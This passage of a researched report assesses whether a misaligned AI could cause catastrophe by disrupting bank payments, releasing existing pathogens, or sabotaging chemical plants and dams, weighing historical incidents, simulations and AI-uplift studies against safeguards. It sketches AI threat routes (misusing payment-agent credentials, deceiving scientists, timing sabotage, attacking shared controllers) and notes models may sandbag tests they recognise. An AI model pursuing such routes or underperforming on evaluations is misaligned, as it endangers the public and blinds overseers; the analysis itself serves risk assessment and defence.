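| The second bank can't send, and the central bank lends the third bank 100 | 200 | Second bank |

Without the central bank's loan, the first and third banks have no cash, though neither has lost anything. The first has paid its debt and is still owed 100, and the third is owed as much as it owes. The loan lets the third bank pay the first. Once the second bank recovers, it pays the third, which repays the central bank. Netting the three debts against each other would have cancelled them without any cash, but only if everyone agreed on what the debts were.

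Banks now hold far more cash than in 2001. In 2018 they had about $2 trillion at the Fed and sent about $2.8 trillion a day, so they depended much less on incoming payments arriving on time.

### The New York Fed's "pre-mortem"

In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) simulated a cyberattack on a large bank using American banks' Fedwire payments and end-of-day balances from 2018. For each day, they assumed that one of the five most active banks could receive payments but not send them, while every other bank made the same payments it had actually made. They counted a bank as impaired if its end-of-day balance fell more than two standard deviations below its average over the previous 30 days.

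On average, only 6 per cent of institutions were impaired, but they held 38 per cent of bank assets, excluding those of the bank under attack. The five most active banks send nearly half of all payments, much of it to one another, so an attack on one mostly hurts other large banks. The journal version, *Cyber risk and the US financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), puts the average share of assets at 31 per cent.

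A bank can count as "impaired" and still be able to make a great many payments. For example, a bank whose balance usually stayed within half a billion dollars of $10 billion might count as impaired at $8.9 billion. The researchers start from an attack that has already succeeded, so their results don't show how likely one is.

The impact of an attack depended heavily on its timing. It was about 11 per cent greater on days of the year known for heavy payments, and about 25 per cent greater on days when the attacked bank was sending unusually large sums. It was about 63 per cent greater on the worst day for each bank, but an attacker would also have to know other banks' payments to pick that day, which the researchers think is unlikely. An AI already working in a bank's payments department could identify when that bank was busiest without breaking into any system.

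In another version, the other banks reacted, and each stopped paying for the rest of the day once its outflows exceeded its inflows by more than they had at any point in 2018. This hoarding raised the number of impaired banks only slightly, but total missed payments could exceed two and a half times a day's GDP. The comparison with GDP probably overstates the damage, because most of the missed payments were between financial institutions, and a payment that arrives a day late doesn't destroy a day's production.

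A longer attack was much worse. The cash needed to bring the impaired banks back to the threshold rose from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion on the fifth, by which time 37 per cent of institutions would have been overdrawn. But this assumes that other banks keep paying as usual for five days and that the Fed does nothing, which it has never done in a payments crisis of this kind.

Failures at small banks and suppliers can also impair large banks. On 23 of the year's 250 working days, a group of banks with less than $10 billion in assets each could have impaired one of the top five banks by failing to pay, although an attacker would have had to choose the right group for the right day. Disabling a technology company that served several large and medium-sized banks would have impaired 60 per cent of bank assets on average.

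### Two real failures

In 1985, the Bank of New York was one of four institutions that cleared most US government bond trades for the big Wall Street brokers. On 21 November, its new software failed after a record day's trading and damaged its database. According to *Discount Window Lending* (Ennis and Price, 2015), bonds kept arriving, and under delivery versus payment the Fed took money from the bank's account for each one. The bank could not send the bonds on to their buyers, so it received no money for them. By 8:30 that evening, it was nearly $30 billion overdrawn.

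The New York Fed kept its payment system open until 2:15 a.m. and then lent the bank $22.6 billion, one and a half times the bank's total assets. The bonds secured the loan. The bank fixed its computers the next day and repaid the loan. Paul Volcker, then the Fed's chairman, told Congress that the effects on markets were "well contained" and that without the loan other banks would have run short of cash (Volcker (1985)).

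The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a harder test because they destroyed offices and telephone lines across New York's financial district. Several banks could receive money but not send it. At one point the Bank of New York was reportedly $100 billion behind on its payments, according to *Payment System Disruptions and the Federal Reserve Following September 11, 2001* (Lacker, 2003). Other banks grew cautious about sending money. McAndrews and Potter estimate that a large bank normally sent about 77 cents more for each extra dollar it received, but only 23 cents on 11 September and 20 cents two days later.

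The Fed filled the gap with money, as their figures show:

| Date in September 2001 | Fedwire payments that day | Banks' balances at the Fed at the start of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,591 billion | $13 billion |
| 11 | $1,216 billion | $13 billion |
| 12 | $1,696 billion | $44 billion |
| 14 | $2,009 billion | $121 billion |
| 21 | $1,832 billion | $13 billion |

After the September 11 attacks, the total value of payments returned to normal within a day, but banks needed several times as much cash as usual to make them. The Fed announced that it was open and ready to lend, and lent about $46 billion on 12 September, according to English's *The Federal Reserve's Response to the September 11 Terrorist Attacks*. Bankers who could not connect to Fedwire read their payments over the telephone to New York Fed staff, who typed them in. Some officials wanted the president to close every bank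 temporarily, but the Fed's vice chair, Roger Ferguson, objected that this could start a panic. There were no bank runs, and English concludes that the wider economy escaped significant harm.

Banks' balances were normal again after ten days, but staff needed weeks to reconcile the bond trades. Failures to deliver government bonds rose from $1.7 billion a day to $190 billion, and traders did not know which of their deals had gone through. The head of operations at one clearing house told Time that he had sent records of $400 billion in bond deals to the Bank of New York by taxi.

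### Corrupted records

After an ordinary outage, banks still know who owns what and can work through the backlog. Recovery is harder when records are corrupted, because banks can no longer rely on them to establish who owns what. The 1985 failure accidentally damaged a database, but the bank noticed within hours. Someone who altered records on purpose could make small changes and keep them hidden.

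Suppose a bank records 10 million transactions a day and an intruder has falsified one in a thousand for 30 days. These figures are invented, but they would make 300,000 of the month's 300 million entries false. Restoring a backup from before the intrusion would remove the false entries but also lose a month of genuine ones, while restoring yesterday's backup would keep nearly all of both. Thirty days is not an extreme assumption, because Eisenbach and colleagues cite an industry report which found that financial firms took more than half a year on average to identify a breach.

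Most large payments leave records with the sender, the receiver and the central bank, so a forger who changes only one set creates a mismatch that auditors can find. Transfers between customers of the same bank have fewer outside copies. Even so, a single bank's records could probably be recovered, slowly and at great expense. Forged records at a technology company that many banks share would be worse. Chang, Dice and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Vulnerabilities at Large US Financial Institutions and Their Third-Party Service Providers*, estimate that a catastrophic event at such a supplier could cost large institutions up to about 60 times as much as a routine incident, mostly through interrupted business.

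### What central banks can repair

Central banks' three main remedies are lending, extending the working day and helping to unwind errors. Lending works best. The Fed could cover even the $1 trillion shortfall in the New York Fed study, since it expanded its balance sheet by nearly $3 trillion in about three months in 2020.

Extending payment hours also helps. *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2025) studies a real attack that forced a technology supplier to banks offline for several days. Banks not directly affected ran short of cash and had to borrow or draw on reserves. But backup plans cut the effect on the supplier's customers by more than half, and sending payments after hours helped stop the disruption from spreading further. This is better evidence than a simulation because the banks could adapt, though it covers only one supplier.

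Reversing errors is the weakest remedy. A Fedwire payment is final, so recovering a mistaken or fraudulent one requires going to court or persuading the recipient to return the money. In 2016 thieves used false Swift messages to take about $100 million from the account of Bangladesh's central bank at the New York Fed, and Bangladesh was still trying to recover part of it years later. Loans can keep a bank open, but they can't repair corrupted records of which customer owns which deposit.

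The remedies also depend on the central bank's systems working and most banks being healthy. Lacker thinks it was lucky that American banks were sound in September 2001. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025), in *When It Rains, It Pours*, found that an attack would have done about 50 per cent more damage during the financial stress of February and March 2020, until the Fed supplied more cash. A bank that expects to be rescued also has less reason to pay for backups, so Ennis and Price favour combining emergency lending with penalty rates and supervision.

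### AI and operational risk

Central-bank research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly treated AI as a new source of familiar problems. Brando and Falajiki report in the New York Fed's online publication that speakers at a 2026 conference on cyber risk considered stolen credentials, outside suppliers and deepfake fraud the most immediate dangers. They add that most financial organisations have nobody responsible for AI risk as a whole.

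These concerns are mainly about criminals, but two of them also apply to a misaligned AI. If a bank authorised an AI agent to make payments, the agent would already have valid credentials, and it would often come from an outside company. If many banks bought the same agent, a single fault could affect them all at once, as with the shared supplier in the New York Fed study. Banks could limit this risk by capping how much an agent can send and keeping records that it can't edit.

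### Could financial disruption alone be a catastrophe?

A payments failure would almost certainly not cause a catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, which sets the economic threshold at halving world output for a decade. That would cost 500% of a year's world output. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so if a payments failure stopped every American business completely for a month, the loss would be about 2% of a year's world output. Stopping every business in the world for a month would cost about 8%.

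A failure could do lasting harm by bankrupting firms and destroying trust in banks, but the damage in comparable historical cases was far below the threshold for a catastrophe. In the Great Depression, when thousands of American banks failed, output in the United States fell by less than a third and returned to its earlier level within a decade. In 1970 a labour dispute closed Ireland's main banks for about six months, and people kept trading with cheques that nobody could clear. This would be hard to repeat in full because shops now depend much more on electronic payment, but it shows that people can improvise credit when they trust each other and expect the banks to reopen.

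If a payments failure killed large numbers of people, the most likely cause would be hunger. Food would still exist, but suppliers might refuse to ship it without payment. Poor countries that import their food would be in the most danger. Governments could guarantee payment to suppliers or ration food. For 15 per cent of the world's population to die, those measures would have to fail in many countries for months. A shorter failure would be more dangerous during a war or a long blackout, when governments need to buy food and fuel quickly and may suspect that an enemy caused the failure.

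## What stands between existing pathogens and a pandemic?

A pathogen in a laboratory freezer can't cause a pandemic unless somebody removes it, and misusing it requires people with practical training as well as knowledge. Pathogens would therefore probably be harder for a weak AI to use than a payment system or a power grid. But if a release succeeded, the disease could spread around the world without further help.

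### Stocks and laboratories

Smallpox has the best-documented stocks. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and countries then destroyed their samples or handed them over. The only official stocks left are in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, which WHO inspects. Its member states have argued for decades about whether to destroy them. Others could still have the virus, since in 2014 American government staff found forgotten vials in an ordinary storeroom.

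Records for other pathogens are much patchier. Hospitals, universities, companies and public health agencies keep collections for diagnosis and research, and nobody has a complete list. The most dangerous work takes place at biosafety level 4, the highest level of containment. About fifty such laboratories were operating in 2023, and nearly twenty more were planned or under construction. National authorities oversee them under very different rules. No international body licenses or routinely inspects them, and the treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspectors.

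National rules are also unsettled. In 2026, the United States introduced a new policy on federally funded research with dangerous pathogens. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who want tighter regulation feared that the policy's vague wording would make the rules harder to understand.

### Why an outbreak is different

An outbreak is harder to contain than a payments crisis, which a central bank can lend money to stop, or a blackout, which can't spread beyond the grid it starts in. An outbreak can cross any border, and nobody can recall an infection. But no officer or control room can start a pandemic with a command, so an AI couldn't gain the power to start one by breaking into one computer.

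Whether an outbreak grows depends on how many people each case infects on average, called the reproduction number, or R. If R were 2, for example, one case would lead to two more, then four, and the tenth round alone would have 1,024. If immunity or changes in behaviour bring R down to 0.9, each round is smaller than the last, and one case leads on average to a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 cases, including itself. The same release could die out in one town or reach most countries, and whoever caused it would have little control over the outcome.

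### Two releases

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted only in 1992 that the military was responsible. Anthrax very rarely spreads between people, so the outbreak ended without reaching beyond the area.

The second release spread worldwide. H1N1 influenza had vanished from people in 1957, and it reappeared in China and the Soviet Union in 1977. By common estimates, it killed around 700,000 people. Many older people had some immunity because they had caught a similar strain when they were young. The virus circulated until 2009, when a different H1N1 strain replaced it.

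Scientists still dispute where the 1977 influenza virus came from. It closely resembled strains from around 1950. Influenza normally changes a lot in 25 years, so most scientists think the virus had been kept frozen. It may have escaped in a laboratory accident, or researchers may have given it to people in a live vaccine trial, wrongly believing it was safe. WHO thought a laboratory accident unlikely at the time, but it relied heavily on the laboratories' own reports. The vaccine explanation fits the virus's age and its rapid appearance in several places, but no document has settled the question.

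Under either explanation, people started a pandemic from an existing stock without intending to. That supports the claim that setting off a destructive system can be easier than building one. However, they were trained staff who already had the material, and an outsider would have neither advantage.

Both events also fell far short of a catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. The 1977 pandemic killed about one person in 6,000, and Covid-19 killed well under 1 per cent of the world's population. A pandemic would have to be many times deadlier than either to kill 15 per cent, and a pathogen that can cause an outbreak usually can't kill that many people. Extinction, which RAND considers in its pathogen scenario, would be even harder to cause.

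### Access, skill and detection

Someone who wanted to cause a pandemic would first need to obtain a pathogen. Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens lock them up, keep inventories and, in many countries, vet the staff who handle them. These measures are weakest against insiders, who have authorized access.

The next barrier is skill. Much laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that people learn by doing a task rather than reading about it. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but still failed with biological weapons. Specialists disagree about how far to rely on this barrier. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, scientists from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that some misuse would need only foundational skills, so relying on inexperience is a poor security strategy.

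After a release, hospitals and public health agencies can notice an unusual illness, isolate patients and start work on a vaccine. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that reducing indoor transmission and developing antiviral drugs that work against many viruses would probably lower the risk too. These measures lower R whether the outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, and nobody has to identify the culprit first.

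### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that sell made-to-order DNA to laboratories can check both the order and the customer. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces American screening rules from voluntary guidance in 2010 to conditions on federal research funding. The government issued a framework with those conditions in 2024, but an executive order in May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace it (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). Laboratories and suppliers then waited eighteen months for the new rules.

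The White House issued rules on synthetic DNA on 5 November 2026. Laboratories with federal life-science funding will have to buy it, and the machines that make it, from suppliers on an approved list. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the main change is that suppliers will no longer mostly vouch for themselves. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology will set standards and test the screening systems. Suppliers must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from more for up to five years.

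The rules don't take full effect until October 2027, and they don't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that many suppliers may screen every customer anyway, but that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to merge two bipartisan bills into one law covering the whole market. Scientists, technologists and former White House officials had called for mandatory screening in June, in an open letter published in GEN, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

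Such a law might also increase screening abroad. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that suppliers who refused to comply would lose access to the world's largest market. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, similarly suggests that American market rules may spread screening through economic incentives rather than diplomacy, alongside efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. This seems plausible for large exporters, but much less so for firms that sell only in their own country.

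Screening is useful against AI because a supplier can refuse a dangerous order no matter how much the buyer knows or whether an AI made the plan. But screening does nothing about samples that laboratories already have.

### Does AI get people past the knowledge barrier?

AI systems now do very well on written tests. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems in their field. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) puts leading models at about 52 per cent on this test and experts at about 22 per cent. The experts' score is low partly because each question has several statements, and a correct answer has to identify all the true ones. Experts also had 15 to 30 minutes a question and couldn't ask colleagues, as many would in a real laboratory.

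AI can also help novices with this kind of work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The AI models often did even better alone, so the novices were getting less out of them than they could have. Almost 90 per cent of participants said the models' safeguards gave them little trouble.

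The largest trial in a real laboratory had a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI and the internet or with the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the novices attempted five tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus. Only four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the other group (6.6 per cent), a difference too small to be meaningful.

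For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. In one routine task, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI, compared with 55.3 per cent without it. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a credible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. So few people finished that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not have an enormous effect, but it does little to rule out a moderate one.

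*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, gives a better explanation of why AI helped so little. It examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for one of the core tasks. The original analysis had counted people as having chosen the right materials if those were anywhere among the items they requested, but many of these people had then used the wrong ones.

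| AI group, one core task | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Started the hands-on work with a plan that could succeed | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate | 21% | 41% |

Bad advice from the models therefore caused some of the failures that looked like clumsiness, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer give that advice. The 41 per cent may overstate how well novices in general would do, because people who spotted the right plan despite bad advice were perhaps also better in the laboratory. Still, the trial is a poor guide to how much current AI could help.

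The two novice studies measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues measured answers to problems on a screen, while Hong and colleagues measured whether physical samples made in a laboratory passed a test. Neither study measured the whole route to a weapon. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some tasks and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks.

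*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* is only partly right to argue that better planning may hardly affect the risk while the physical stages remain so hard. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI raises someone's chance of making a workable plan from 20 to 80 per cent, and that 1 per cent of workable plans succeed. The overall chance of success rises from 0.2 to 0.8 per cent, which is still small but four times as large, and that matters if many people try.

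### Developers' tests and safeguards

Developers' own tests at first found no clear effect of using their models, but later results worried them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 trial by Anthropic with 30 experts that found no significant benefit. In a later trial, people using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. That trial tested planning, but a laboratory trial with eight people found no evidence of a benefit.

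Anthropic released Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help a novice make a weapon. OpenAI and Google DeepMind took similar precautions with new models that year, as Bengio and colleagues describe. The safeguards include filters that check users' requests and the models' answers. Anyone who runs a model from downloaded weights can remove the filters.

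In a trial described in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company gave novices five hours to write a plan with either its new model, Beam, or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Because the trial compares the two models with each other, it tests whether releasing Beam adds to the existing danger, but it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. Reflection says the study was too small for statistical significance and involved no laboratory work.

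A misaligned model could also distort such tests. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that a model may deliberately do badly on a test if it recognises that it is being tested. Low scores are therefore less reassuring when a model's aims are in doubt.

### A weak AI with and without people

A weak AI without human help almost certainly couldn't start a pandemic with an existing pathogen today. AI can direct some laboratory equipment. *ABC-Bench* (2026), for example, describes an OpenAI model that wrote and ran a routine procedure on a laboratory robot. But even the most automated laboratories need people. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses one in Shanghai where AI agents plan experiments and run the instruments. People built it, prepared and restocked its supplies, and stepped in when equipment failed. Its demonstrations involved no living cells or animals.

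A willing human could do the physical work but would probably lack the access and skill. The novice trials are the most relevant evidence, though they may understate how much a misaligned AI could help. Participants had to work out what to ask, and often asked poor questions. An AI pursuing the project as its own goal could take the lead, point out mistakes and keep going for months. It would still rely on a beginner, who would have to obtain material that suppliers and laboratories try to keep from such people.

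A deceived scientist would be more useful to the AI than a willing novice, because the scientist may already have the training, the laboratory and the permission to order supplies. The AI would then need skill in persuasion more than knowledge of biology, and none of these trials measured persuasion. The deception would be hard to keep up, because scientists understand their own materials, colleagues and safety committees review dangerous work, and a supplier may question an order. A weak AI might fool one of these people briefly, but it would probably have to fool several of them for weeks.

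## How dangerous are chemical plants and dams if they are made to fail?

A failure at a chemical plant or dam can kill thousands of people within hours, and the deadliest dam disaster on record may have killed 240,000. Computers can move the valves or gates at many of these sites, so an AI might be able to cause a release without a scientist's help. But each site can harm only its own region, and there are usually several safeguards to prevent a bad command from causing a disaster.

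Chemical plants and dams are dangerous because they store poison or energy. A factory may keep a toxic gas as a liquid under pressure. If the tank opens, the liquid boils into a cloud that can drift over nearby homes. Flammable liquids and gases can burn or explode, which mostly harms people close by. A reservoir holds water above the people downstream, and it can release energy equal to the water's mass times gravity times the height it falls. When the Banqiao dam in China burst in 1975, about 701 million cubic metres of water escaped in six hours. If that water fell 10 metres on average (an invented figure), it released about 7 × 10^13 joules, slightly more than the Hiroshima bomb, though far more slowly.

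### Four disasters

| Disaster | What escaped | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Banqiao and 61 other dams, China, 1975 | Water | 26,000 to 240,000 |
| Pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, 1984 | Toxic gas | About 3,800 to more than 20,000 |
| Two dams above Derna, Libya, 2023 | Water | About 6,000 to 20,000 |
| Kakhovka dam, Ukraine, 2023 | Water | Dozens to hundreds |

The range for 1975 is wide partly because the Chinese government kept the details secret for years. The highest figure also includes about 140,000 deaths from hunger and disease after the flood. The low figure for Bhopal is an official count, while the high ones add people who died of their injuries over the following decades. Russian and Ukrainian officials reported a combined total of fewer than a hundred deaths from the Kakhovka flood, but the Associated Press later found evidence of hundreds.

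Kakhovka is the only one of the four disasters that people probably caused on purpose. Russian forces held the dam, and most outside investigators think an explosion inside it caused the breach, though Russia denies responsibility. Bhopal's owner, Union Carbide, blamed a saboteur, but most independent accounts blame neglect and poor design. The Chinese and Libyan dams failed in extraordinary storms after experts had warned about them. At Banqiao, the hydrologist Chen Xing had recommended 12 sluice gates, but the builders installed five. An AI could not have caused the storms, but it could have waited for one before sabotaging a dam.

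Warnings saved many lives when the Banqiao dam failed in 1975. In Shahedian, a community just below the dam, people evacuated, and 827 of 6,000 died. The neighbouring Wencheng commune did not evacuate, and about half of its 36,000 residents died. The death toll from a dam failure therefore depends heavily on whether telephones and local officials can deliver a warning, as well as on the amount of water.

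### How many sites there are

The United States publishes unusually good counts of its hazardous sites, but each register measures something different.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires a facility to register and prepare a risk management plan if it holds more than a set quantity of certain toxic or flammable substances. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) reports 81 accidents at 11,510 registered facilities in 2023. In 2014 there were 147 accidents at 12,396 facilities, so the yearly rate fell from about 1.2 to 0.7 accidents per 100 facilities. EPA sorts the processes at these facilities into three programmes. Program 1 has the fewest requirements and covers processes that have had no accident with off-site effects in the past five years and whose worst-case release would not reach homes, schools or other public places. Program 3 has the most requirements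 and covers much of the chemical industry.

The Department of Homeland Security used a broader definition and counted about 45,000 facilities with hazardous chemicals in 2023. GAO's *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 audit by Congress's watchdog, reports that the government had classed about 3,200 of them as high-risk, mainly because of the amounts and concentrations of dangerous chemicals they held. More than 89 million people live or work within two miles of facilities that use high-risk chemicals. That figure does not predict how many people a release would kill, because the wind carries a gas cloud in one direction and many of the chemicals cannot form one.

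Nearly 17,000 of more than 92,000 American dams have "high hazard potential", according to the engineering society ASCE (2026). The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Dams* explains that if one of these dams failed, the flooding downstream would probably kill somebody. A dam above one occupied farmhouse could therefore be in the same class as a dam above a city. The classification also doesn't reflect how likely a dam is to fail, according to *Risks*, an online analysis of the national dam inventory that cites the inventory's own definitions.

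Inspectors rate a dam's condition separately from its hazard. States regulate 13,421 of the high-hazard dams. According to figures in the Association of State Dam Safety Officials' *Dam Safety in the States*, 2,434 of these, or 18 per cent, are in poor or unsatisfactory condition, and another 1,554 have no condition rating.

### What stops one bad command

An *industrial control system* consists of the computers and devices that run physical equipment such as valves, pumps and breakers. Engineers assume it will sometimes give a wrong command, so they add protection that does not depend on it.

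The most reliable protections work without a command. EPA calls measures *passive* if they need no human, mechanical or other energy input, such as a wall around a tank to catch a spill or a vessel strong enough to hold the highest pressure the process can produce. A spillway without gates is similar, because water runs over it once the reservoir is high enough. A relief valve has a moving part, but pressure in the tank usually pushes it open against a spring, so a hacker cannot keep it shut by sending a command.

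*Active* measures, such as alarms and gas detectors, need power or machinery. A *safety controller* is a computer, separate from the main control system, that detects dangerous conditions and shuts the plant down. It protects against an intruder in the main system only if the intruder cannot also reach the safety controller. Operators can also close a valve by hand or order an evacuation, but if they rely on false readings, they may not know that anything is wrong.

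These layers can also fail together without an attacker. At Bhopal, the relief valve opened, which kept the tank from bursting but let the gas out. Equipment that should have neutralised or burned the gas was out of service or too small for the release. A weak AI would find it much easier to cause a release at a plant like that than at one whose owners maintain every layer, but an outsider would often find it hard to tell which kind a plant was.

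The simplest protection is to store less of a toxic chemical. A plant that keeps a day's supply instead of a month's can release only a small fraction as much, no matter who controls its computers.

### Two intrusions

In 2017, intruders put malware into the safety controllers of an oil and petrochemical plant. The US government did not name the plant, but the British government placed it in Saudi Arabia, according to Hart Energy. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, who worked at a Russian defence ministry research institute. Prosecutors allege that he and others designed the malware to let the plant run unsafely while everything appeared normal. Instead, it caused a fault, and the safety controllers shut the plant down twice. The group then tried to break into an American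 company that ran similar refineries, but failed. In 2022, the FBI warned in *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* that the institute was still targeting energy companies.

The case is evidence for both sides of the weak-AI argument. It shows that an intruder can reach a safety controller, which removes some of the independence that engineers rely on. But the attack took a state institute months of work, and the controllers failed in the safe direction. Even if the malware had disabled the protection, an explosion or leak would have required something else to go wrong in the plant, and relief valves and operators might still have prevented a disaster. A more careful intruder might have avoided the fault, so the good outcome was partly luck.

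The second intrusion needed less skill and did almost no harm. On 7 April 2025, hackers took control of a dam in western Norway and released 500 litres of water a second for four hours before anyone stopped them, according to Insurance Journal's *Norway Spy Chief Blames Russian Hackers for Dam Sabotage in April* (2025). They opened a single remotely controlled valve, and SecurityWeek reports that this did not endanger the surrounding area. They released 7,200 cubic metres in total, about one hundred-thousandth of the water that escaped at Banqiao. A valve limits the flow however long it stays open, whereas a breach grows as the water tears away more of the dam.

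The four-hour delay is more worrying than the amount of water, because it suggests that nobody was watching closely. The head of Norway's security service blamed Russian hackers. Fortune (2026) reports that European officials think Russian sabotage aims partly to spread fear and discord. If that was the purpose here, the hackers may not have wanted a flood, and we can learn little from the case about how much damage they could have done. Many control devices can be reached over the internet, but most of them control nothing that could kill many people.

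### American chemical security since 2023

The main American programme for protecting chemical plants against terrorists has not operated since its legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate (Axios, 2023). The authority had still not been renewed in September 2026.

Under the programme, high-risk facilities had to meet 18 security standards, including ones for fences, access control and cybersecurity, and federal inspectors visited to check that they did. Owners now decide what security they need. CISA, the cybersecurity agency that ran the programme, was planning to strengthen the physical and cybersecurity standards when the programme's authority lapsed. The agency still offers voluntary help, but GAO found that its chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 in the year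 to September 2025, and that it now does fewer site assessments and gives less help with cyber incidents.

Companies and officials told GAO that the greatest loss was the vetting of workers and visitors against the terrorist watchlist. The programme had vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list. GAO has recommended that CISA offer voluntary vetting, but the Department of Homeland Security rejected the recommendation. Vetting helps against human insiders, but it would not detect an AI agent with access to a plant's controls. The loss of the cybersecurity standards and inspections probably matters more for that danger.

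EPA's risk management rule is still in force, but it deals with accidents, and in February 2026 the agency proposed loosening it. A 2024 version of the rule required some refineries and chemical manufacturers to adopt at least one practicable passive measure, or a combination of other measures that protected people equally well. EPA wants to drop this requirement before companies have to comply in 2027. Companies would still have to study safer technologies, but only for new processes. EPA estimates that the whole proposal would save about $235 million to $240 million a year. The Office of Management and Budget's 2026 agenda listed the change as still at the proposal stage.

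EPA argues that accidents were already falling and that it has no data showing that the stricter rules would prevent more of them. This argument is reasonable for accidents but much weaker for deliberate attacks, because accident records from plants that were never attacked don't show how well those plants would withstand an attack. Passive measures are especially valuable against a hostile AI because it cannot switch them off.

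### Why one site is not enough

Reaching Bostrom's threshold of about 1.2 billion deaths would take 5,000 disasters as deadly as the highest estimate for the 1975 disaster, or 60,000 as deadly as a high estimate for Bhopal. If every facility on EPA's register had an accident that killed 20,000 people, as in that Bhopal estimate, the total would be about 230 million deaths, less than a fifth of the threshold. This could not happen in practice, because many of the facilities are far from any large population and others store substances that could not kill so many people.

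The flood from one failed dam can overwhelm the next dam downstream and start a cascade of failures, but the cascade stops at the end of the river. The deadliest floods in history, in China in 1887 and 1931, may each have killed about 2 million people, or 1/600 of the threshold. Maas and colleagues use a lower threshold of a million deaths across several regions. That is easier to reach, but it would still take about five disasters with death tolls matching the highest estimate for 1975.

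An AI could attack many sites at once more easily than a human team could, especially if the sites used the same make of controller. But plants differ in what they store and how their equipment fits together, so a command that is dangerous at one plant may do nothing at another or just shut it down. The attacks would also have to be nearly simultaneous, because after the first few disasters, operators elsewhere could disconnect their networks, run equipment by hand and lower their reservoirs.

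The economic criterion, halving world output for a decade, is no easier to meet. It would require damaging a large share of the world's industry. Destroying a large chemical complex could interrupt supplies of fuel, fertiliser or medicines for months, but other countries also make these products, and companies can rebuild.

A single disaster would be most dangerous if a government mistook it for an act of war. In April 2025 Pakistan said it would treat any Indian attempt to stop or divert Pakistan's share of river water as an act of war. If an upstream dam released a deadly flood during a crisis, Pakistan's leaders might well suspect India. Unlike the 2008 hoax call, the flood would be real, so a phone call would not be enough to end the alarm.

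So far, states have reacted to such events with restraint. Norway responded to the dam intrusion by publicly blaming Russia four months later. Ukraine blamed Russia for the Kakhovka flood, and the war continued without the use of nuclear weapons. But neither victim had nuclear weapons of its own, so these cases are weak evidence about what Pakistan or India would do.

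## Is infrastructure becoming easier to operate from a distance?

Infrastructure is becoming easier to operate from a distance, mainly because power grids now include millions of small generators, batteries and meters that companies monitor and control over networks. Counts of industrial control devices visible on the internet are weaker evidence, though people usually cite them. With likely decoys removed, these counts have risen by only a few per cent since 2024, and they leave out equipment that an intruder can reach only through a company's own network.

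### How internet scans count devices

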